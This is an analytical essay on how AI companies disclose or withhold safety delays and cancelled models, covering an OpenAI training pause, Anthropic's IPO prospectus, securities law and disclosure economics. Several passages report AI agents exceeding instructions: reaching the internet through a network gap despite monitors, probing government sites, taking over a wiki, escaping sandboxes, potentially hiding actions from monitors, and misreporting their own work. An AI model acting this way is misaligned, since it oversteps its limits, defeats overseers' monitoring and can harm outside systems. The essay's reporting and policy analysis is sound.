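Anthropic later released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners, according to Anthropic's system card for the two models. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later version, Anthropic still warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks, but it thinks it can block enough of the dangerous uses to sell access for other work. Because Anthropic did not say in April how strong the safeguards had to be, outsiders cannot tell whether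 Fable 5 met a fixed standard or whether Anthropic settled on the standard after seeing what the safeguards could do.

### OpenAI's training pause, September 2026

On 26 September 2026, two days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. A reader could easily have concluded that those incidents caused the pause.

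OpenAI's own report gave a different cause, an incident on 20 September in which a model used a gap in the network restrictions to reach the internet and send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the report at length. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect it if it did. The company considered the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but it was the first since OpenAI had tightened security after the Hugging Face attack.

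The report includes details that reflect poorly on OpenAI. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that when its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Outsiders can compare the response with the rule only because OpenAI published both documents, and if the rule covered the September alert, staff overran the limit by about two hours.

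OpenAI also mentioned that it would not resume training the model involved. This too was a cancellation, although the model may have been an experiment that OpenAI never meant to release. The model has no public name, and news coverage focused on the pause.

OpenAI stated its condition for resuming in two ways. In the statement that Condon quotes, it promised to wait until it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", which only OpenAI could judge. In its report, the condition was to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. The second version is better because someone could in principle inspect that work, but OpenAI still didn't specify what result would be good enough.

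OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone who relied on the company's public statements would have thought its most advanced models were still on hold.

The length of the pause is also uncertain. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* repeats OpenAI's figure of 11 days, counted from 20 September. But in its first report OpenAI wrote that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the others. If Condon is right about the timing, OpenAI made that second decision on 25 September, and the general pause lasted about six days. OpenAI's October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), does not separate the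 two steps.

To show that it had met its condition, OpenAI described an exercise in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and some of these flaws let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. In the post that The Tribune quotes, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get onto the internet without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

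Outsiders can verify one part of this account. The exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and a public record of the flaw. This shows that the agents found real weaknesses, but not how many they missed.

OpenAI then said it would train its most advanced models without live internet access until better safeguards justify restoring it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not said what those better safeguards would be. An older condition also seems unresolved. In August, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. The October statement covers advanced training in general and does not mention that run.

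| Decision | Condition for going ahead | Who decided to go ahead | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | None stated | OpenAI, citing outside research | At each release |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | More safety tests | OpenAI | At the release in August |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | None for this model; better safeguards for later ones | Anthropic | At the launch of Fable 5 |
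| Training pause, 2026 | Closing the gap and more red-teaming | OpenAI | 22 days after training resumed |

### Reasons for saying little

One good reason for companies not to publish everything at once is that they may not yet know what happened. Altman said in September that OpenAI had petabytes of agent activity to examine and was trying to balance transparency against "gaining a clear understanding" of it. A rushed account can be wrong, and a correction seldom gets as much attention as the original.

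Security is another reason for withholding information. OpenAI's agents had found vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, and Altman said it was up to those companies whether to disclose them. This is a strong reason not to describe a flaw before someone has repaired it, but it does little to justify withholding the fact that a model failed a test.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Even in the long Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of several kinds of source. Full test results for an unreleased model could show competitors what a developer's next product will do and which of its methods failed. But that information loses value quickly because the industry replaces its best models every few months. A company worried about competitors could announce a cancellation immediately, give the general reason, and publish the results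 six months later.

Critics answer that a company that chooses what to disclose can leave out whatever it likes without outsiders knowing. OpenAI's record in 2026 gives them some support. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report, notes that the company acknowledged some incidents only after other people had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository. OpenAI officials also knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be right, but outsiders could not judge the resemblance without knowing about the takeover.

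OpenAI responded on 16 September with a voluntary procedure, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six incidents. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate it and decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that involve notifying another organisation, have no deadline, so the most serious incidents could take the longest to appear.

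OpenAI's incident-reporting framework can reveal information about models that never launch. Two of the first six reports concerned unreleased models that had uploaded files to the internet without being told to, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. However, OpenAI designed the framework for incidents, which do not include decisions to cancel a model. Twelve days after the framework appeared, the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. OpenAI also cautions that the reports are not a complete list and do not show how often models misbehave.

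Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, seems to accept much of the criticism. Chen told Wired that decisions about AI development "need evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can ...".

### What independent trackers measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in 2023 by a team led from Stanford University, is the best-known attempt to score AI companies on openness. It uses 100 indicators of what a company discloses about how it builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index grades each company on a flagship model that is already available, so a developer could cancel other models without disclosing it and keep its score.

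METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in a report published in early November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to help from AI. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. Reviewers with that kind of access could find out about cancelled models if the company agreed to let them ask. But METR was estimating the speed of development, and neither its report nor the Stanford index scores what Anthropic discloses about unreleased models.

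Even when outside reviewers have access to a company's systems, some of the company's statements may go unverified. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

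## Securities filings and Anthropic's delayed training run

A company that sells shares to the American public must file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, and investors who lose money can sue if those documents misled them. Anthropic came under these rules in the autumn of 2026, when it raised $81 billion in what Ortutay calls the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. In its prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential investors, Anthropic mentioned that it had put off training a new model. Five weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a safety measure that looks like the same delay.

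### What a listed company has to file

A company that wants to list its shares first files a registration statement on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus. It can submit drafts confidentially before filing publicly. Anthropic announced its first draft in a two-paragraph notice, without a price or number of shares. National Law Review (2026) dates that draft to 1 June and counts five confidential amendments before the public filing of 26 October, which Anthropic amended again on 2 November. The company cannot sell shares until the statement takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. SEC staff may ask the company to support a claim or say more about a risk, but they do not certify that the document is true.

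Once listed, the company files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. It must also file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, after certain events, such as a large acquisition, a bankruptcy, the departure of a senior executive or a serious cybersecurity incident. Product delays and failed safety tests are not among these events. An AI developer would therefore probably have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy), but not a delay meant to prevent such a theft. Companies may use the form to report anything else they think investors should know.

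A private company files none of these reports. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, also covers private sales, so the company still may not lie to the people who buy its shares, but the public does not see what it tells them. While Anthropic was private, outsiders had to piece its finances together from other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found $8 billion of convertible notes in Amazon's quarterly report and a $134 million holding in a closed-end fund. Those filings show who paid for Anthropic's models but don't include the models' test results.

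OpenAI is still private. It confidentially submitted its own draft filing in June and should list by early 2027 (Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). It therefore had no public filing in which to mention GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled the model's release in September. Companies must publish their confidential drafts before they list, so readers may eventually learn what, if anything, OpenAI told the SEC about the cancellation.

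### When a delay is material

Securities law is mostly concerned with material facts. The Supreme Court settled what "material" means in fraud cases in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court ruled that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. If an event is uncertain, courts weigh both how probable it is and how large its effect would be on the company as a whole.

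Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a quarter and expects a new model to add $2 billion in the next one. Safety tests then find a fault, and executives see a 30% chance that repairing it will delay the launch by a quarter. The expected loss is 0.3 × $2 billion, or $600 million, which is 6% of the developer's usual quarterly revenue. Most investors would want to know about it. The fault might also affect models already on sale. If there is a 10% chance that the developer has to withdraw them at a cost of $8 billion, the expected loss is $800 million, which is more than the expected loss from the delay even though a withdrawal is less likely.

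A court would not do the sum so mechanically, and the justices set no percentage at which a fact becomes material, but much depends on the size of the company. Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes in more than $100 billion a quarter. An expected loss of $600 million is less than 0.6% of one quarter's revenue, and Alphabet's lawyers could reasonably advise it to say nothing. The same fault in the same model could be material at a company that sells little except AI and immaterial at a conglomerate, even though the danger to the public is the same.

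### Silence and half-truths

Companies do not have to disclose every material fact. *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) involved a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil. Macquarie had not discussed with investors a coming international rule that would restrict the fuel's use in shipping, and its shares fell by about 41% after it revealed that customers were renting less storage. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue over a "pure omission" under the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue, only over an omission that makes a statement misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells a half-truth by saying he had dessert.

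An AI company that has never told investors about a model can usually cancel it without telling them. But if it has said the launch is on schedule and then decides to cancel, any new report it files must correct that statement.

Even after *Macquarie*, the SEC can still act against a company that omits information that SEC forms require, including known trends that are likely to affect results. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 also lets people who bought shares in an offering sue over required facts missing from the registration statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company is therefore least free to withhold information in the weeks before it lists.

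Warnings about future risks can also be half-truths. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed investors to sue, reasoning that a warning that something "could" happen can mislead people if it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

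The same court went further in a case against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The court held that the warning could be misleading even if, as Facebook argued, the misuse had not yet hurt its business at the time. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the ruling stands in the states where most leading AI developers have their headquarters.

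The rulings make it risky for these companies to write that "safety concerns could delay our models" when safety concerns have already delayed one. They can leave the subject out, if no form requires it, or disclose that the delay has happened.

### What Anthropic told investors

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic disclosed in its public S-1 of 26 October that it had recently decided to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new base model. The delay would last "more than a month" and give Anthropic time to better protect its weights from theft. In the same passage, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Anthropic did not explain why it included the delay. The likely reason, given the *Alphabet* and *Facebook* rulings, is that the warning alone would have presented as a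 possibility something the company had already done.

The October filing is the earliest version known to mention the delay. Reuters reporters saw a draft in September, before the document was public, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The Reuters story, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), does not mention a delay. This is only weak evidence that the draft didn't mention one either, since a short news story about a 261-page document could easily leave out a sentence.

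Few people seem to have noticed the sentence in October either. Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* picked out the more dramatic ones, such as extinction, blackmail by AI models, hackers and lawsuits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) made the delay its headline on 19 November, the day trading began, after investors in the offering had committed their money.

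The other risk factors describe how a release decision can go wrong. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. In the draft that Wang and Soni saw, Anthropic also wrote that models may realise they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a passage on abilities that are discovered only after a launch and may force the company to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

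Those passages are about releasing a model that Anthropic should have held back. Holding a model back can also cost the company revenue. In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It called its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on that work unclear. Together, these statements describe a company that earns more when it releases models often and can't be sure that its tests will show when it should stop. Companies are rarely this frank in press releases about the pressure on a release decision.

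After reading the full S-1, thezvi thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. As thezvi read it, the company told investors that most of the slowdown Amodei had called for in September would have to apply to the whole industry, and that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI. The delayed training run is a small counterexample, because Anthropic accepted the delay alone. The founders' letter in the same filing, quoted by Boston 25 News, describes the company as "deeply values-driven". Investors could find support for either view in the filing.

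### One delay, announced twice

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The two announcements differ more in tone than in substance:

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic delayed | Pretraining of a new frontier base model | Pretraining of its next model |
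| For how long | "More than a month" | At least six weeks |
| Why | To protect the weights from theft | To protect the weights and improve alignment |
| How it presented the delay | As an example of what safety can cost shareholders | As a voluntary step towards slower development |

Tech Trenches treats them as one delay, which is very probably right. The stage of training, the rough length and the main reason all match, and a developer rarely has two new base models waiting to start in the same autumn. But the filing gives no dates, so it could in principle describe an earlier delay that had already ended. The added reason also needs explaining. Anthropic may have decided after October to use the extra time for alignment work as well, or its lawyers may have included only the reason that mattered most to investors.

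If it was the same delay, the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei announced it. Legal restrictions on publicity before an IPO might explain the wait, since a company is not supposed to promote its shares outside the prospectus. But Amodei still published a long essay on slowing down AI in September, while the SEC was reviewing the draft. It is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that Anthropic preferred to announce a delay after its shares were sold.

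Anthropic does not appear to have filed an 8-K about the delay. The news reports of 30 November rely on the essay, and none of them mentions a filing. The company almost certainly did not need to file one, because a change to a training schedule is not among the events that require an 8-K and the prospectus had already covered the central fact. Its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. Ortutay reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the annual report may be the next document in which it has to describe the schedule to investors who can sue.

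The essay contained more explanation than the prospectus. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others. The company was also setting up computing systems designed to make the weights harder to steal, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News). These measures are specific, but Amodei did not say what level of security or alignment would be enough to begin the run. OpenAI's conditions for ending its training pause in September have the same gap.

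Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had held back the general release of some newer models because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Scripps News reports "costly delays" to both internal and commercial launches. Chief executives rarely mention delays to internal deployments.

But the news reports don't name those models or date the decisions. The dates matter legally. If Anthropic held back an important model before 19 November, investors who bought in the offering could ask whether the prospectus should have disclosed this. If it did so afterwards, *Macquarie* probably protected its silence. Anthropic kept selling new models in the meantime. Tech Trenches notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

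### Who could check it

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see when training starts. Anthropic's own documents are the only public source for both dates, and Anthropic also decides when the security work is finished.

The prospectus makes the claim more believable than an essay alone would. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing, concedes that something was probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Under Section 11, that risk extends to the directors and the banks that sell the shares, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore had a reason to ask Anthropic for evidence of the delay before they put their names to the document, but any evidence they saw is private.

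METR also had a chance to see the plans. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, and the company probably made the decision during that time. But they were there to measure how fast the models were improving, and they have not vouched for the training schedule.

A lawsuit could force Anthropic to produce its internal calendar, but investors can sue only over a loss, and they seldom get access to a company's documents until a judge allows the case to proceed. The *Alphabet* case took more than five years from complaint to settlement. It also required a fall in the share price, and Anthropic's share price rose on 30 November.

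### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 that day, up 15.9%, according to Ortutay. There are several reasons to doubt that the rise shows investors reward caution, though such evidence would be very good news for anyone who wants AI companies to disclose more of it.

The prospectus had disclosed the delay before the share price moved on 30 November. In theory, the price of a widely traded share already reflects whatever the company has made public. The Supreme Court relied on that theory in *Basic* when it let shareholders sue without showing that they had personally read the company's false denials. Either investors had missed the sentence in the prospectus, or something else moved the price.

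Other events may also have pushed the shares up that day. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, Tech Trenches reports, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Nolan puts the rise at about 7% when the market opened, so more than half of it came later. Nolan also mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. On 5 December, Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

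The shares were volatile before the essay appeared. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that they had dipped below the IPO price of $83 the week before. They had therefore recovered by more than 10% before Amodei published the essay. A single day's prices are not enough to separate the essay's effect from this volatility. One can conclude at most that the delay did not drive investors away.

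There was little cause for alarm because the delay did not affect any product already on sale. A training run that starts in January affects sales months later, if at all. Investors might have reacted very differently if Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5.2.

### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to twelve months. By that measure, Anthropic gave up a sizeable part of any lead it had. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi thinks this is only sometimes true.

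*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much later dangerous AI capabilities would arrive because Anthropic delayed a training run. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's model gives a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low largely because Anthropic did not stop its research when it delayed the run. Its staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the later run starts from a better position and makes up much of the lost time.

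In the essay, Amodei also announced a measure that may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cause longer delays.

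These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who think AI companies should pause. Nobody can test the figures against experience yet. The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers, because it seems right that a rule applying to every new AI model would slow things down more than a single late start.

Both assessments can be correct. The six-week delay may erase a real part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. The figure of two or three days also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic claimed, that its weights will be harder to steal. If the new security prevents a single theft, the delay was worth it regardless of its effect on that timeline.

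### Whom the filings serve

Anthropic wrote its risk factors for investors who could lose money on its shares. In the passages that Boston 25 News quotes, the company describes models that take harmful actions at scale or improve faster than it can make them safe, and says this "could adversely affect our business". It also lists an accident at another developer as a risk, because that could bring a public backlash and new regulation. Harm to other people counts as a risk factor to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws that affect the company.

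Securities law is meant to work this way, and it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for following it. But it limits what the public can expect from these filings. Investors need to know that a delay may reduce revenue, while people exposed to the model would want to know what the tests found, whether the fault also affects models already on sale, and whether employees are still using the model that failed. Companies don't have to disclose any of this on SEC forms unless it matters to the share price. Congress has occasionally used financial reports for other purposes, such as by requiring mining companies to include their safety records, but it has not done so for AI.

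Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but this makes less difference here than one might hope. Its directors must weigh the interests of the people the company affects alongside those of its shareholders. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that this duty could reduce the value of their shares. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty. A hospital that criminals attacked with a stolen copy of Claude might be able to sue Anthropic for negligence, but it could not sue over what the prospectus left out unless it owned shares.

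## Why companies announce some safety delays and stay silent about others

Usually, no law requires a developer to tell anyone that it has held back a model. It can publish a long document, give a newspaper an interview, put one sentence in a prospectus or say nothing. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary products. They first concluded that if a seller can prove what it knows, buyers' suspicion should push it to disclose even bad news without a legal requirement.

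### Why silence should look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers cannot see inside, but they know a box holds at most 100 apples and the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie, but may be vague or say nothing. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller with even one apple therefore does better by stating the number.

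Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot falsify them. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that the hidden data is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

Suppose everyone knows that several AI developers have just tested new models. The developer whose model passed easily announces it. Customers then suspect the others, so a developer whose model narrowly failed says how narrow the failure was to keep people from imagining something worse. The developer with the next-best result then has the same reason to speak. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst result is secret and everyone can guess what it is.

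Unravelling requires disclosures that are truthful, cheap to make and easy to check afterwards. Grossman's example is the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world doesn't qualify, because it isn't detailed enough for anyone to verify. OpenAI's statement that it has an "extremely high bar" for released models is closer to the doctor's claim.

Voluntary disclosure also depends on buyers being suspicious. The economists Daughety and Reinganum found in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* that a small fraction of customers who naively buy as if every product were very safe weakens a firm's incentive to disclose. Consumer chatbots probably have many such customers.

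### Hiding among firms with nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the business. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether managers have such information. If some firms have nothing to disclose, a firm with bad news can be mistaken for one of them by staying silent.

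An example shows how much a firm can hide by staying silent. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each firm has a test result with probability p. A firm without a result says nothing, because it cannot prove that it has none. A firm with a result publishes it only if quality is above some cut-off t.

A firm exactly at the cut-off earns the same either way, so t must equal the average quality of all the silent firms. Some of these never tested. They make up 1 − p of all firms, and their average quality is ½. The others are hiding a result below t. They make up pt of all firms, and their average quality is t/2. This gives

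t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

which simplifies to pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0 and has the solution

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If three-quarters of firms have a result, p is 0.75 and t is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 1/3. A third of the tested firms fall below the cut-off, so a quarter of all firms hide a bad result. Another quarter have no result, so half of the silent firms are hiding a bad one. Buyers pay silent firms 1/3, which overpays those with bad results, whose average quality is 1/6, and underpays the untested ones, whose average quality is 1/2.

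More testing reduces hiding only slowly. Even if 99% of firms have a test result, the cut-off for disclosure is about 0.09, and 9% of all firms still withhold bad results.

Secret launch plans, like secret tests, let a developer cancel a launch without arousing suspicion. All the leading developers say they test their models, so outsiders can be fairly sure that a model close to release has test results. But outsiders are much less sure whether any model was close to release. A developer that launches nothing for three months may have cancelled a dangerous model, or may simply have had nothing ready.

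A company can't delay a model unnoticed when people are expecting it. OpenAI publicly promised an open-weight model in 2025 and explained the model's second delay the week before it was due. If GPT-6.1 Astra had disappeared without an announcement, customers would have noticed the gap in the 6.1 series. By contrast, nobody was waiting for the unnamed second model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

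A silent company can also be prompted to disclose when investors learn bad news about it from another source. Kwon (1988) modelled this in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Managers may reveal what they had been withholding because it now looks better than what investors fear. In the example above, if buyers discover that a silent firm's quality cannot be higher than 0.6, the cut-off falls from 1/3 to 0.2, so a previously silent firm with a result of 0.25 now publishes it.

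Google's disclosure in September fits this pattern. Its mitigating details, such as that Gemini had done no damage, became useful to Google only once the Journal asked, because until then nobody knew about the break-ins.

### Danger as good news

The models above assume that a seller and its customers agree on which results are good, but in AI they may not. A finding that an AI model is dangerously skilled at hacking worries the public, but it also suggests that the model is very good at programming. A finding that a model misreports its own work has no similar appeal to customers.

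Companies have mostly been more open about a model's dangerous skills than about its faults. OpenAI volunteered its fears about GPT-2 and about the first Astra model's hacking ability, and Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview. But the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults from a newspaper, and about the failures of OpenAI's model for long tasks only after staff had regained some access to it.

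The training pause of September 2026 is an exception, because OpenAI published an unflattering account of it. But other people were already exposing what its agents had done, so OpenAI was in much the same position as the silent firm in Kwon's model. Half a dozen cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly since the sample leaves out delays that companies never mentioned.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

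Economists have a serious objection to requiring companies to publish every result, including bad ones, because a company can avoid publishing bad news by not looking for it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) write in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

Suppose customers will pay 100 for a product that tests have shown to be safe and 40 for one shown to be unsafe. The product is safe with probability 0.6, and the test costs 5. If customers know that nobody has tested it, they pay the average, 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. If the company says nothing and customers don't know why, they pay s.

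| | Company tests | Company does not test |
|---|---|---|
| It must publish any result | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 − 5 = 71 | 76 |
| It may stay silent | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × s − 5 = 55 + 0.4s | s |

If the company must publish its results, testing costs 5 and brings no gain on average, so the company does not test. Customers don't hold this against it, because they know it has no result to hide.

If the company may stay silent, testing is more profitable than not testing whenever 55 + 0.4s is greater than s, the price customers pay a silent company. This is true for any s below about 92. Customers never pay a silent company more than 76, because silent companies are at best average, so the company tests. Customers expect this and conclude that a silent company has found something bad, which lowers s to 40. The right to stay silent therefore produces more information, but the company earns 71 on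 average, less than the 76 it would get if it could convince everyone that it had not tested.

This good result depends on testing being cheap for every firm. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) let the cost vary from firm to firm. Some firms then don't test even when they may keep the results secret, and firms with bad results can hide among them, as in Dye's argument. A duty to publish reveals the bad results that exist but reduces the number of tests. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they found no simple condition that determines which.

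Their case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI than for most products. In their model, voluntary disclosure encourages extra tests, which benefit the public because some turn out well and customers then buy a good product they would otherwise have avoided. With a powerful AI model, the main worry is a bad result, and the people it endangers may never have bought anything from the developer. They gain little from a rule that encourages tests but lets the developer withhold alarming results.

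The example omits other reasons developers have to test. A company that finds a fault can often repair it. Suppose a repair costs 20 and lets the company show that the product is safe. Testing then yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (100 − 20) − 5 = 87, which is more than 76 even if the company has to publish everything. An AI developer also needs to know whether its coding agent deletes files or ignores instructions, because customers would soon find out.

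So a duty to publish probably wouldn't stop developers from testing for faults that annoy customers. It is more likely to discourage tests for dangers that customers would not pay to remove, such as a model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, even though these tests matter most to everyone else.

Legal risk can discourage testing even without a duty to publish. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, suggested in September 2026 that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. If this risk raised the cost of the test in the example from 5 to 25, and customers assumed that silent companies had not tested, the developer would get about 65 from testing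 and 76 from not testing, so the test would no longer be worthwhile. But a developer can reduce this liability by testing more carefully. For example, Gemini could not have entered three real companies' networks if its test environment had lacked an internet connection.

The standard reply to the objection is to require companies to run tests as well as publish the results, as several proposed laws would. Polinsky and Shavell accept this reasoning, writing that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should certainly make them disclose it.

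Regulators rarely know enough to require all the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to flame but not whether the smoke was toxic. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps and would go out of date much faster. A developer could run every test on the list and avoid the open-ended investigation most likely to find something new. Required tests would still be better than none, and they would make it harder for developers to claim ignorance, because outsiders would know that a result must exist.

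### What a company gains by announcing a delay

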